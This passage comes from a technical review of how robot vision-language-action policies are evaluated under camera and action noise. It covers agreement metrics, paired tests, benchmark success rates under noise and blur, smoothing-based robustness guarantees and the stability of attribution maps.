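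| Noise strength σ | Expected squared change in the scores | Chance of a flip, m = 0.2 | Chance of a flip, m = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.003% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 2.3% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.076 | 16% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.304 | 31% | 48% |

The squared change is the same for both images, but the chance of a flip is very different. If a test set contained equal numbers of each, agreement at σ = 0.1 would be about 78%, and nearly all the flips would come from the image where the two actions were almost tied. Agreement therefore depends on the proportion of near-ties in the test set, and percentages from two studies can't be compared without knowing that proportion for each. When there are more than two actions, the chance of a flip is at least the largest of the pairwise chances and at most their sum.

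### When squared error and KL divergence are equivalent

The formula that links squared change to KL divergence, for a Gaussian policy with the same fixed spread σₐ in every component, takes only a few steps to derive. If noise moves the mean action from μ to μ′, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a given action a is

ln( p(a) / p′(a) ) = ( ‖a − μ′‖² − ‖a − μ‖² ) / (2σₐ²)

Write a − μ′ as (a − μ) + (μ − μ′) and expand the square. The term ‖a − μ‖² cancels, which leaves

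( 2(a − μ)·(μ − μ′) + ‖μ − μ′‖² ) / (2σₐ²)

KL divergence is the average of this over actions drawn from the clean distribution. On average a − μ is zero, so

KL = ‖μ − μ′‖² / (2σₐ²)

With a fixed σₐ, MSE and KL divergence therefore rank all perturbations identically. The constant still matters when comparing policies with different σₐ. If noise moves the mean by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 for a policy with σₐ = 0.1 and 2 for one with σₐ = 0.05, although the MSE is the same.

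The spread of the policy's action distribution also has to stay the same under noise. If noise doubles the spread in one component without changing the mean, the squared change in the mean is zero but the KL divergence is 0.32. The derivation also needs the spread at each image to be equal across action components. Zhang and colleagues argue that treating all components equally is reasonable because they whiten the actions, which rescales them to equal spread and removes correlations, but whitening equalises the spread over the whole dataset, not at each image.

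The equivalence fails completely when two different actions are both good. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle by steering left (−1) or right (+1), and the policy does each half the time, with a spread of 0.1 around each value. The average action is 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle.

| Effect of noise on the policy | Squared change in the mean action | KL | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
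| Steers right 90% of the time | 0.64 | 0.51 | None |
| Always steers straight ahead, with the same spread | 0 | 49 | Every time |

The squared change is zero in the disastrous case and large in the harmless one. Comparing single draws instead of means doesn't help, because even when the noise has no effect, a clean draw and a noisy draw land on opposite sides half the time, and the average squared difference is about 2. KL divergence does detect the disaster, but it is also positive for the harmless change. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their assumption of one dominant course of action with recorded arm paths from only four of their 41 tasks.

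### A policy can be steady and wrong

None of the calculations so far asks whether the clean action was any good. An experimenter can compare the noisy action a′ with the policy's own clean action a, or with the demonstrator's action a* in the same recorded state. The two squared distances are related by

‖a′ − a*‖² = ‖a − a*‖² + ‖a′ − a‖² + 2(a′ − a)·(a − a*)

If noise pushes the action equally in all directions, the last term averages to zero, so the error against the demonstrator is the clean error plus the change that noise causes.

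Two policies can rank differently depending on whether their noisy actions are compared with their own clean actions or with the demonstrator's. Suppose each policy outputs a single action component. Policy A's clean action is 0.30 away from the demonstrator's, and noise moves it by 0.01. Policy B's clean action is 0.02 away, and noise moves it by 0.10. Measured against their own clean actions, A has an MSE of 0.0001 and B has 0.01, so A looks a hundred times steadier. Measured against the demonstrator's action, A's MSE is 0.0901 and B's is 0.0104. A policy that ignored its camera and always output the same action would have an MSE of zero against its own clean actions at any noise strength.

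In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 failed all 125 trials of putting a ring on a square peg, a task it had trained on. If background noise didn't change its actions on that task, the action deviation would be zero, but the policy would still fail.

When noise pushes the action consistently in one direction, the last term in the equation can be negative, and the noisy action may even be better than the clean one. Detecting this requires comparing both actions with the demonstrator's. But the demonstrator is an imperfect reference too, since a policy that steers right where the demonstrator steered left gets a large error even when steering right is a good action. Recorded demonstrations also contain no correct action for the states a policy reaches after its own mistakes.

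### From one step to a whole episode

A test on recorded observations is a one-step test, whereas a closed-loop test lets the policy act on noisy images and live with the consequences. The results can differ enormously even when every single error is small. Suppose noise displaces a robot's hand by about 1 mm at each of 100 steps, and the policy's reaction multiplies the existing error by k before the new one is added:

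eₜ₊₁ = k·eₜ + new error

| k | Effect of the policy's reaction | Typical error after 100 steps, random directions | Error if every push has the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Corrects a fifth of the error | 1.7 mm | 5 mm |
| 1 | Corrects nothing | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | Makes the error slightly worse | 411 mm | 2.6 m |

A one-step test would give 1 mm in every row. It doesn't measure k, which determines whether the arm completes its task. The last column matters because some effects of noise have a constant direction, such as the brightening caused by clipping.

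Real errors can also be irreversible. *ε̃* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a study of the random numbers from which VLA models generate actions, gives the example of a robot stacking cubes. One inaccurate motion knocks a cube down, and the robot then faces a different problem that a correction of a few millimetres won't solve.

In *PICA-WAM*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a test between the two extremes to study policies that predict future video along with actions. They generate a sequence of 32 actions from a clean image and another from a perturbed image of the same scene, carry out each sequence without new camera input, and measure the distance between the hand's two end positions. For a baseline policy, this drift was about 16 mm. Millimetres are easier to interpret than action MSE, but the measure leaves out the gripper, the hand's path and any later correction. The perturbations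 were blur, fog and changes in lighting, background or camera angle, so the 16 mm is not a direct measure of the effect of Gaussian noise.

Total reward and success rate include all of these effects. Total reward is the sum of the rewards in an episode, averaged over episodes, and some versions discount later rewards. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a training bonus for predictable behaviour, on the hypothesis that policies which react less to small variations will cope better with sensor noise. A fair test of this hypothesis has to count only the original reward, because the bonus would raise the scores of predictable policies even if they did no better at the task. However, total reward does not show which actions went wrong, and its scale differs between tasks.

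Success rate is the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task. A jar that was almost closed counts the same as one the robot never touched, and estimating the rate precisely takes many episodes. Lee and colleagues ran 50 trials per version on a real robot and found 40% success for π0.5 and 68% after their correction for the random start. If the trials are independent, each rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 9 to 47 points. Qiao and colleagues used 500 simulated episodes per condition, so their standard error is at most about 2 points. But their planner executes 25 steps before replanning, and episodes last at most 50 steps, so it can replan only once. A policy that uses new camera images more often could have a quite different success rate under the same noise.

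### Paired tests and the policy's own randomness

An experimenter can attribute a change in the action to noise in the image only if everything else stays the same, so in a paired test they run the policy twice from an identical state and change only the image. Zou and colleagues replayed recorded demonstrations, saved the simulator's full state at five moments in each episode, and loaded each state into scenes with different lighting, backgrounds or camera positions. They then checked that the simulator state and the hand's pose matched the originals.

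Qiao and colleagues likewise restored each simulator state exactly, with no pixel differences across 1,200 images per model. They added noise only to the image that the model receives, leaving the goal image, the physics and the test for success unchanged. They also fixed the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values, to make the noise reproducible. Using the same noise for two policies prevents one from getting an easier draw, but the test must still be repeated with other draws. For a linear policy with one output, the squared change from a single draw has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean, so one noisy image gives a very unreliable estimate for one state. Qiao and colleagues used three draws per state and averaged over 100 states.

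Both papers also compare the effect of the perturbation with a difference that should be large. Zou and colleagues divide the change in the network's internal features by the change between two different moments of the same episode, so a value of 1 means the perturbation changes the features as much as real progress in the task does. Qiao and colleagues divide the spread between the predicted effects of different actions by the shift that noise causes in each. On TwoRoom, the baseline's ratio was 2.2. Scaling action MSE in the same way would make it much easier to judge whether 0.002 is large.

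The measurement also has to account for the policy's own randomness. If an agent samples its moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two samples on the same clean frame will match only 54% of the time. For a diffusion or flow-matching policy, the action is π(x, z), where x is the image and z is the random start. If M is the average squared distance between an action and the mean action for that image, two runs with independent starts differ by an expected squared distance of 2M on the same image.

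Lee and colleagues measured M for GR00T N1.7, a VLA model from NVIDIA, with 64 random starts on each of 120 recorded observations per dataset. M was 5.59 on data from one robot and 3.30 on data from another. An unpaired test would therefore give a change of about 11.2 or 6.6 even with no noise in the image. These values are sums over a whole sequence of actions, so they aren't comparable with an MSE per action component. Averaging 64 runs for each image would reduce the 11.2 to 0.17, but giving both images the same z takes far less computation.

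Pairing works because a given start has much the same effect on every image. Under the simplified model that Lee and colleagues analyse, the action is μ(x) + S(x)·z, where μ(x) is the mean action and the matrix S(x) sets the spread. With the same z, the paired difference is

μ(x′) − μ(x) + [S(x′) − S(x)]·z

If the noise leaves S unchanged, z cancels and only the change in the mean remains. In experiments with GR00T, a given start pushed the actions in similar directions across different images and instructions. The average cosine similarity was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.95 on the other, where 1 means the same direction, so most of the sampling effect should cancel.

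Zhang and colleagues treat the output of π0.5 as fully determined by the masked image, and they don't mention fixing the random start. If the start varied, each squared change in an ISS map would include a contribution of 2M unrelated to the blur. The action MSEs in their noise test are only 0.002 to 0.011, which suggests they either fixed the start or found that varying it made little difference.

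Setting z to zero would also remove the randomness, but it changes the policy slightly. Lee and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded at 95.7% of simulated tasks with a start of zero and 93.8% with random starts. Using one fixed random start can be misleading because the effect of noise may depend on the start. In the obstacle example, one start may lead firmly to the left, while another may be so close to the boundary between left and right that a little noise in the image switches the side. A good test therefore repeats the paired comparison with several starts and measures both the average and the spread of the differences.

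## How much input noise can policies take before they fail?

The VLA models tested so far keep most of their success rate under moderate Gaussian noise on the camera image, then lose it over a narrow range of noise strengths that depends on the model and the task. Several published results on "noise" are actually results on blur, which some policies tolerate far less well.

### Where success collapses

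The most detailed measurements come from *StableVLA*, which tested several models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark where a robot arm handles household objects on a table. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which one to pick up, Goal varies what to do with them, and Long requires several steps in a row. Each success rate comes from 500 episodes per suite, so its standard error is at most about 2 percentage points.

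The noise came from a software library, imagecorruptions, that grades each kind of corruption into five severity levels. The paper tested levels 3 to 5 in simulation. It doesn't give the value of σ for each level, but the library's standard settings for Gaussian noise are 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 46, 66 and 97 grey levels. Its standard blur widths at those levels are 3, 4 and 6 pixels. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5 had these success rates:

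| Severity | Noise σ | Success with noise | Blur width | Success with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 96.8% | 0 | 96.8% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 95.4% | 3 pixels | 54.4% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 85.3% | 4 pixels | 16.5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 30.7% | 6 pixels | 0.4% |

Noise of 46 grey levels makes an image look very grainy, yet it lowered π0.5's score by little more than one point. Raising the severity from 4 to 5 lowered the score by 55 points, although it would only double the expected squared change in a linear policy's action.

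A simple model of grasping produces the same shape. Suppose a grasp succeeds if the hand is within 10 mm of the right place along one direction, and noise causes a normally distributed position error. The success rate is 99% when the error's standard deviation is 4 mm, 79% at 8 mm, and 47% at 16 mm. Weak noise barely lowers the success rate because nearly all the errors still fall within the tolerance.

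OpenVLA, an older model, fails at much lower noise levels. Its average success rate over the four suites fell from 69.8% on clean images to 22.7% at severity 3 and 1.4% at severity 4. *RobustVLA* reports nearly the same result on LIBERO, where OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of episodes with σ = 70 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is close to severity 4.

π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 96.0% to 51.4% in that test. The paper also reports that its own fine-tuned version of π0 beat the original by 74.7 points when the noise reached 35% of the pixel scale, or about 89 grey levels. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the original π0 can't have been above 25.3% there. The paper doesn't state how many LIBERO episodes each figure covers, so the sampling error is unknown.

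### Gaussian noise against Gaussian blur

The gap between noise and blur for π0.5 matters for attribution because blur is a common probe. On LIBERO-Spatial, every model in *StableVLA* did at least as badly with blur as with noise of the same severity.

| Model | Clean | Noise, severity 3 / 4 / 5 | Blur, severity 3 / 4 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 50.2 / 0.6 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% |
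| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6% | 90.4 / 89.2 / 67.8% | 86.8 / 80.6 / 46.6% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.4 / 92.0 / 29.8% | 41.4 / 10.8 / 0.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0% | 98.2 / 93.8 / 32.4% | 89.2 / 56.2 / 3.8% |
| StableVLA | 96.2% | 96.0 / 92.8 / 74.0% | 91.6 / 83.0 / 49.4% |
| StableVLA, softmax variant | 72.2% | 71.4 / 50.6 / 9.4% | 38.6 / 11.6 / 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, and VLA-Adapter is a much smaller model. The paper's own model, StableVLA, is VLA-Adapter with a filter added between the part that processes images and the language model. The model in the last row uses a variant of that filter built only for comparison. It failed more than a quarter of the clean trials, so its 71.4% at severity 3 is a drop of less than one point. Blur at the same severity lowered its success rate by 34 points.

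The order doesn't always hold, even within the same paper. On LIBERO-Goal, VLA-Adapter succeeded in 79.4, 53.4 and 26.0% of episodes with noise, but 87.6, 72.6 and 26.8% with blur. Noise and blur have different units, so equal severity doesn't mean equal strength, and a milder blur can easily reverse the comparison. The "motion blur" in *RobustVLA* is, according to its formula, a Gaussian blur with a width of 1 pixel. π0 succeeded in 93.7% of episodes with this blur, against 51.4% with the noise.

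Noise also did more damage than blur on a real two-armed robot. *StableVLA* tested four tasks with 10 trials per setting, adding the corruption digitally to the robot's camera images. It used defocus blur at severities 3 to 5 but noise at 2 to 4, because stronger noise had made every model fail in preliminary tests. The table gives the results for π0.5, with losses averaged over the three severities.

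| Task | Clean success | Loss with noise | Loss with defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100% | 63.3 points | 16.7 points |
| Throw a basketball | 80% | 60.0 points | 33.3 points |
| Pour water | 70% | 60.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Pack a doll | 80% | 63.3 points | 33.3 points |

Each average is from 30 trials and has a standard error of up to about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The switch from Gaussian to defocus blur isn't a good explanation either, because defocus blur also cut π0.5's success on LIBERO-Spatial to 43.2, 17.6 and 6.8%. Image size might matter, since a blur a few pixels wide erases less of the scene in a larger image, but the paper doesn't test this. Real damage to the image was milder than the digital noise. Oil on the lens lowered π0.5's success by 10 to 30 points, and a plastic cover lowered it by 20 to 40.

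### A noise column without Gaussian noise

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, alters LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions, one of which it calls sensor noise. The benchmark's "Noise" column covers motion blur, Gaussian blur (1 to 10 pixels wide), zoom blur, glass blur and fog, but no Gaussian noise. Fei, Wang and colleagues generated 500 altered tasks per suite for each dimension, or 2,000 for this column.

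| Model | Original tasks | "Noise" column |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without the wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 17.6% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% |

Success on clean inputs predicts little about success under noise. UniVLA and π0 differ by one point on the original tasks but by 54 points on the blurred and foggy ones. After this first round, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most models solved and kept 1,601 for the noise dimension of the final benchmark. The success rates of π0 and OpenVLA under noise changed only slightly, to 79.0% and 15.2%.

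The column averages over five corruptions and a wide range of strengths, so it doesn't show which corruption, or how much of it, makes a policy fail. A score of 79% could mean that every corruption lowered performance slightly, or that strong Gaussian blur made the policy fail and the rest had no effect.

### Noise on images and noise on actions

Noise can also enter after the policy has chosen its action, through worn motors or a faulty connection. *RobustVLA* calls actions the most fragile part of a VLA model. Noise of 0.05 on each action component (2.5% of the allowed range) cut π0's success to 52.4%, and π0 failed completely at 0.1. Image noise had to reach 27% of the pixel scale to do similar damage.

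This comparison between image noise and action noise is not quite fair. Image noise is spread over thousands of pixels, and much of it averages out inside the network, whereas action noise reaches the arm directly. The action test therefore measures how well the policy recovers from disturbances to the arm's motion, not how well it interprets a noisy image.

Errors also do more harm when they are always in the same direction, as the calculation of accumulated errors in the previous section suggests. π0 succeeded 63.5% of the time with uniform random noise between −0.04 and 0.04, but only 23.0% of the time with a constant offset of 0.03, even though that offset is smaller than the largest random values.

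The paper reports 31.4% success under Gaussian action noise at σ = 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with its other results because π0 supposedly fails completely at a third of that level. A value of 0.03 would fit those results much better, so 0.3 may be a typo.

### Why tasks differ so much

Longer tasks give noise more chances to cause a failure. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, π0.5 had a success rate of 58.4% on LIBERO-Object but 13.0% on LIBERO-Long. The effect is even clearer on CALVIN, a benchmark that gives the robot five instructions in a row and stops at the first failure. Noise at severity 3 hardly affected the StableVLA model on LIBERO-Spatial but cut its average number of completed instructions on CALVIN from 4.17 to 2.02.

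If every instruction has the same chance s of success, the expected number completed is

s + s² + s³ + s⁴ + s⁵

An average of 4.17 corresponds to s = 0.94 and an average of 2.02 to s = 0.71. Chaining the instructions therefore makes the loss look larger, but success on individual instructions also fell. One likely reason is that CALVIN tests the robot in an environment it did not see in training, so the policy has to handle noise and unfamiliar images together.

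How much noise a policy can take also depends on the precision the task requires. In the grasping example, when the error has a standard deviation of 4 mm, 99% of grasps succeed with a tolerance of 10 mm, but only 79% succeed with a tolerance of 5 mm.

Some policies also get images from more than one camera. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's image with a black frame but kept the wrist camera's image, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3% of tasks. With both images black, success was close to zero. The wrist camera may also explain much of the 25-point gap between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT in their noise results, though the two versions came from different training runs.

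A policy that has memorised where objects usually are relies less on the image. Fei and colleagues found that adding distractors barely reduced the performance of five of their models, while moving the target object reduced it sharply. Noise would have little effect on such a policy as long as the objects stayed in their usual places, so high success under noise doesn't prove that the policy perceives the scene well.

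Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested the extreme case in which the image contains no useful information. They trained a small VLA model on short movements with instructions such as moving an object down or to the left. They then varied the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed, with 100 cases per condition. The model moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the correct image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Guessing would give 50%. The misleading image did more harm than having no image, which suggests that corruption that makes an image resemble a different scene can be worse than corruption that erases the real one.

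The amount of training data also affects how well a policy withstands disturbances. *RobustVLA* tested π0 on a real robot, where it always picked up a bowl when nothing was disturbed. Under a mixture of disturbances to images, actions, instructions and surroundings, its success rate was 37.5% after training on 25 demonstrations, 60% after 50 and 65% after 100. A ranking of two models could therefore partly reflect how many demonstrations each received.

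Ranking figures from different papers is therefore unreliable. For π0 on LIBERO-type tasks, one paper reports a success rate of 51.4% "with noise" and another reports 79.4%, but the first figure is for strong Gaussian noise and the second is for a mixture of blur and fog.

Averages can also hide plain errors. *StableVLA* lists π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Goal as 8.2% with slightly brightened images, but 97.2% with stronger brightening. The first figure should probably be 98.2%. Using 98.2% instead would raise π0.5's average over the 18 corruptions at that severity from 87.2% to 92.2%, which would remove most of the 6-point lead held by the paper's own model.

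### Adding noise on purpose to get a guarantee

The results so far apply only to the disturbances tested. A smoothed policy, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to its input at every step, including in normal use, has a guarantee against any change to its observations up to a certain size. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved this guarantee for whole episodes in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

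Suppose an adversary adds a change δₜ to the observation at step t, before the policy adds its noise. The adversary may watch the episode and adapt, but the total change has a limit B:

√( Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² ) ≤ B

Let p be the policy's success rate with its own noise and no adversary. Whatever the adversary does within the limit, the success rate is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the same function as in the earlier formula for flipped choices, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

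The bound comes from the worst possible arrangement of failures. The adversary shifts the centre of the noise by B in some direction. This does the most harm if the policy succeeds when the noise in that direction is below some threshold c and fails when it is above. Without the adversary, the policy succeeds with probability p = Φ(c/σ), so c = σΦ⁻¹(p). With the adversary, it succeeds only if the noise before the shift is below c − B, which has probability Φ((c − B)/σ). Substituting for c gives the bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). If the failures lie anywhere else, the same shift turns fewer successes into failures. The hard part of the proof is showing that an adversary who adapts during the episode can't do better.

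More noise lowers B/σ but usually lowers p as well. For a policy with 90% success under its own noise and an adversary with B = σ, the guaranteed success is Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61. If the noise doubles and success stays at 90%, the guarantee rises to Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 0.78. If success falls to 60%, the guarantee drops to Φ(0.25 − 0.5) = 0.40. Doubling the noise raises the guarantee only if success stays above 78%.

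The averages for π0.5 show the same trade-off with measured success rates. They apply to the library's standard values of σ, with fresh noise at every step.

| σ | Success with noise | Guarantee for B = 0.18 | Guarantee for B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 95.4% | 75% | 14% |
| 0.26 | 85.3% | 64% | 19% |
| 0.38 | 30.7% | 16% | 3% |

The least noise gives the best guarantee against the weaker adversary, while the middle value is best against the stronger one, though 19% is a weak guarantee. The strongest noise is worst in both cases because the noise alone ruins the policy's performance.

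Estimating the success rate from a finite number of trials lowers the guarantee further. If a policy succeeds in 450 of 500 episodes, its true success rate could be as low as about 88% at 95% confidence, and the guarantee for B = σ falls from 0.61 to about 0.57. If a real robot succeeds in all of 10 trials, its true success rate could be as low as 74% at the same confidence, and the guarantee is only 0.36.

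The same bound works for total reward. Suppose a game agent under its own noise always scores 0, 10 or 20 points, with at least 10 in 90% of episodes and 20 in 60%. Its expected reward is 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 = 15. Applying the bound to each threshold for B = σ gives 10 × 0.61 + 10 × 0.23 = 8.4.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also certifies single actions. The agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and picks the highest. If the averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are q₁ for the best action and q₂ for the runner-up, the choice can't change as long as the change to the observation is smaller than

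(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

With q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.5, this is 0.13σ. The guarantee is only that the action stays the same, so a wrong action can also be certified.

The main weakness of both guarantees for camera images is that B adds up over pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Raising each number by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change of size √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5. That is more than eight times σ when σ = 0.18, so even a policy that succeeds 95% of the time under its own noise has a guaranteed success rate of practically zero after one such image.

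## How much does an attribution map change when the input is noisy?

Noise can change an attribution map even when the action stays the same. Researchers usually compute one map from the clean image and another from the noisy image, then summarize the comparison in a single number. The choice of metric matters because cosine similarity, a popular one, can be close to its maximum even when two maps rank the features in opposite order.

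### Comparing two maps

Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of scores and measures the angle between the two lists. For a clean map e and a noisy map e′, it is

cos = (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖)

It equals 1 when the maps are proportional, so doubling every score makes no difference.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank. If dᵢ is the change in rank of cell i, and there are n cells without ties, it is

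ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

This gives 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.

A third option compares only the k highest-scoring pixels in each map. The overlap is the number of pixels that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. If two maps share four of their top five pixels, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

The three-feature example of the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) had expected scores of 7.5, 6.6 and 5.46, although the third feature had no effect on the action. Suppose noise reverses the map to 5.46, 6.6 and 7.5, so that the useless feature comes out on top. The cosine similarity is

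(2 × 7.5 × 5.46 + 6.6²) / (7.5² + 6.6² + 5.46²) = 125.5 / 129.6 = 0.97

The score is high because all three features share an offset of 5.46. Subtracting it leaves (2.04, 1.14, 0) and (0, 1.14, 2.04), whose cosine similarity is only 0.24.

| Measure | Original map against reversed map |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 |
| Cosine similarity without the common offset | 0.24 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.99 |
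| Spearman's rank correlation | −1 |
| Overlap of the single top feature | 0 |

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's own average, so a shared offset can't inflate it.

Rank correlation has the opposite weakness. In a map of 49 cells where five stand out clearly and the other 44 are almost tied, a little noise can shuffle the 44 completely and leave the top five unchanged. The expected rank correlation is then only 0.28, although the overlap of the top five is perfect. A good test therefore reports the overlap of the top cells alongside either rank correlation or Pearson correlation.

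### Relative Input Stability

All of these measures ignore how much the input changed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) traces the first formal stability measure to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who proposed in 2018 that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Their measure is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input, within a small neighbourhood of the original input. Later versions average over the neighbourhood instead of taking the largest value.

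Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, turned both changes into relative ones. Their Relative Input Stability (RIS) is

RIS = max over x′ of ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min )

The formula divides by e and x feature by feature, and the small constant ε_min keeps the denominator above zero. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means a less stable map. The maximum covers only altered inputs x′ for which the model predicts the same class as for x. The 2018 measure has the same condition, which matters because a map should change when the model's behavior changes.

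Agarwal and colleagues argue that this condition isn't strict enough, since a network can reach the same prediction in a different way. They therefore propose two variants that divide by the change in the network's hidden layer or in its raw outputs. The output variant is the natural one for a robot arm because the change in the action can serve as the denominator, while "same prediction" has no obvious meaning for continuous actions.

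RIS can be misleading when an attribution score is close to zero, because it measures relative change. Suppose noise changes the input by 10% and the clean map is (4, 1, 0.01). If the last score rises to 0.03, RIS is 20. If the first score falls from 4 to 3 instead, RIS is only 2.5. A trivial change in an irrelevant feature therefore produces an RIS eight times as high as a large change in the most important one. RIS is undefined if a score in the clean map is exactly zero. It is also undefined if the clean image contains a black pixel, unless the program handles that case separately.

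In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues measured RIS on policies trained to play six games. The policies receive images in Breakout and Pong, and a list of numbers in the other four games. The table shows the five methods they ran on all six.

| Method | Dunk City Dynasty | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | 2.62 | 21.1 | 7.4 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
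| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 0.66 | 5.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.47 | 2.80 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| SARFA | 1.07 | 6.41 | 54.2 | 10.4 | 0.65 | 2.29 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 1.36 | 4.88 | 54.7 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 3.57 |

The first three methods work backwards through the network, and the last two perturb the input. Their stability ranking depends on the game. The perturbation methods were clearly less stable on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, but SARFA was the most stable of the five on Dunk City Dynasty, and GradientSHAP was the least stable on Pong.

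The formula in Xiong and colleagues' paper also omits the same-prediction condition. In Cart Pole, a policy balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, and a small change in the pole's angle can reverse the direction of the push. Some of the high values for Cart Pole could therefore come from maps that correctly reflected a change in action. The benchmark describes the input changes only as minor, so the table can't show how stability declines as noise increases.

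### Why gradients are fragile, and what SmoothGrad does

Agarwal and colleagues cite several papers from 2018 to 2020 that found that tiny changes to an input could substantially change the explanation. One is "Interpretation of neural networks is fragile", by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou. These early papers dealt mainly with classifiers and showed that an attribution map can change even when the prediction is stable.

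A function of one pixel shows how the two can come apart:

f(x) = x + 0.02 · sin(100x)

The ripple changes the output by at most 0.02, but the slope is 1 + 2cos(100x), which varies between −1 and 3. Shifting the pixel by 0.031, about eight grey levels, can take the slope from one extreme to the other while changing the output by only 0.031. A gradient map would mark the pixel as strongly positive at one point and negative at the other, although the output is almost the same at both.

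SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With many copies, the average slope in this example is

1 + 2cos(100x) · exp( −(100σ)² / 2 )

Noise of σ = 0.03 shrinks the ripple's contribution to about 1% of its original size, so the slope stays between 0.98 and 1.02. In general, the average gradient over noisy copies of an input x equals the gradient of the policy's average output over those copies. SmoothGrad therefore gives the gradient of a smoothed policy, whose output at x is that average. The resulting map describes the original policy fairly if the noise removes only meaningless ripples. If the noise also hides a small ball, the map describes a policy that can barely detect the ball.

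Because the noisy copies are random, two runs on the same clean frame would give different maps. With the 20 copies and σ = 0.1 that Beylier and colleagues used for their game agents, the slope in the ripple example has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.20 for 50 copies.

They also take the absolute value of each score, which stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. A pixel with a true slope of zero and an error of 0.32 would get an average score of about 0.25. Many such pixels could add up to a large total, which may partly explain why SmoothGrad assigned so much of the attribution to the background in their custom Pong game.

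However, their main results don't depend on single pixels, because they add up the scores over each object, such as the ball or a paddle, and average over 50 frames. They found differences between training algorithms using another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and the same differences appeared with SmoothGrad, plain gradients and blur. Totals for whole objects are thus more reliable than individual pixels, at least on clean frames. Their experiment doesn't test whether the totals are also reliable on noisy frames.

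In Agarwal and colleagues' own comparison, SmoothGrad was on average 12.7% more stable than the other methods on the variant of RIS based on hidden layers. They used 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. The data were tables of credit, bail and income records, so the result may not carry over to a policy that takes camera images as input.

### The noise test of ISS

The most direct evidence for a VLA model comes from a test Zhang and colleagues ran on π0.5. They used only the 200 episodes (5% of the total) whose actions had changed least under noise on the full images. The simulator labelled every pixel as part of the robot, a task-relevant object or support, or a nuisance region. They added noise of σ = 0.25 to the nuisance regions only, clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, and compared the clean and noisy attribution maps.

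The test covered three kinds of map. ISS measures how blur changes the action. The attention map scores each image patch by the attention it receives in the last layer of the model's image encoder, averaged over that layer's heads. The token norm is the magnitude of the vector that the encoder uses to represent the patch.

| Map | Action MSE | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.002 | 0.995 |
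| Attention | 0.002 | 0.959 |
| Token norm | 0.011 | 0.999 |

Zhang and colleagues plot the two columns against each other and conclude that ISS offers the best combination. But token norm has a more stable map than ISS, which comes out ahead only because its action MSE is lower. Action MSE shouldn't depend on the attribution method, because the policy produces its clean and noisy actions whether or not anyone computes a map. With the same policy, noise and episodes, all three rows should have the same action MSE, but token norm's is more than five times as high as the others, and the paper doesn't explain why.

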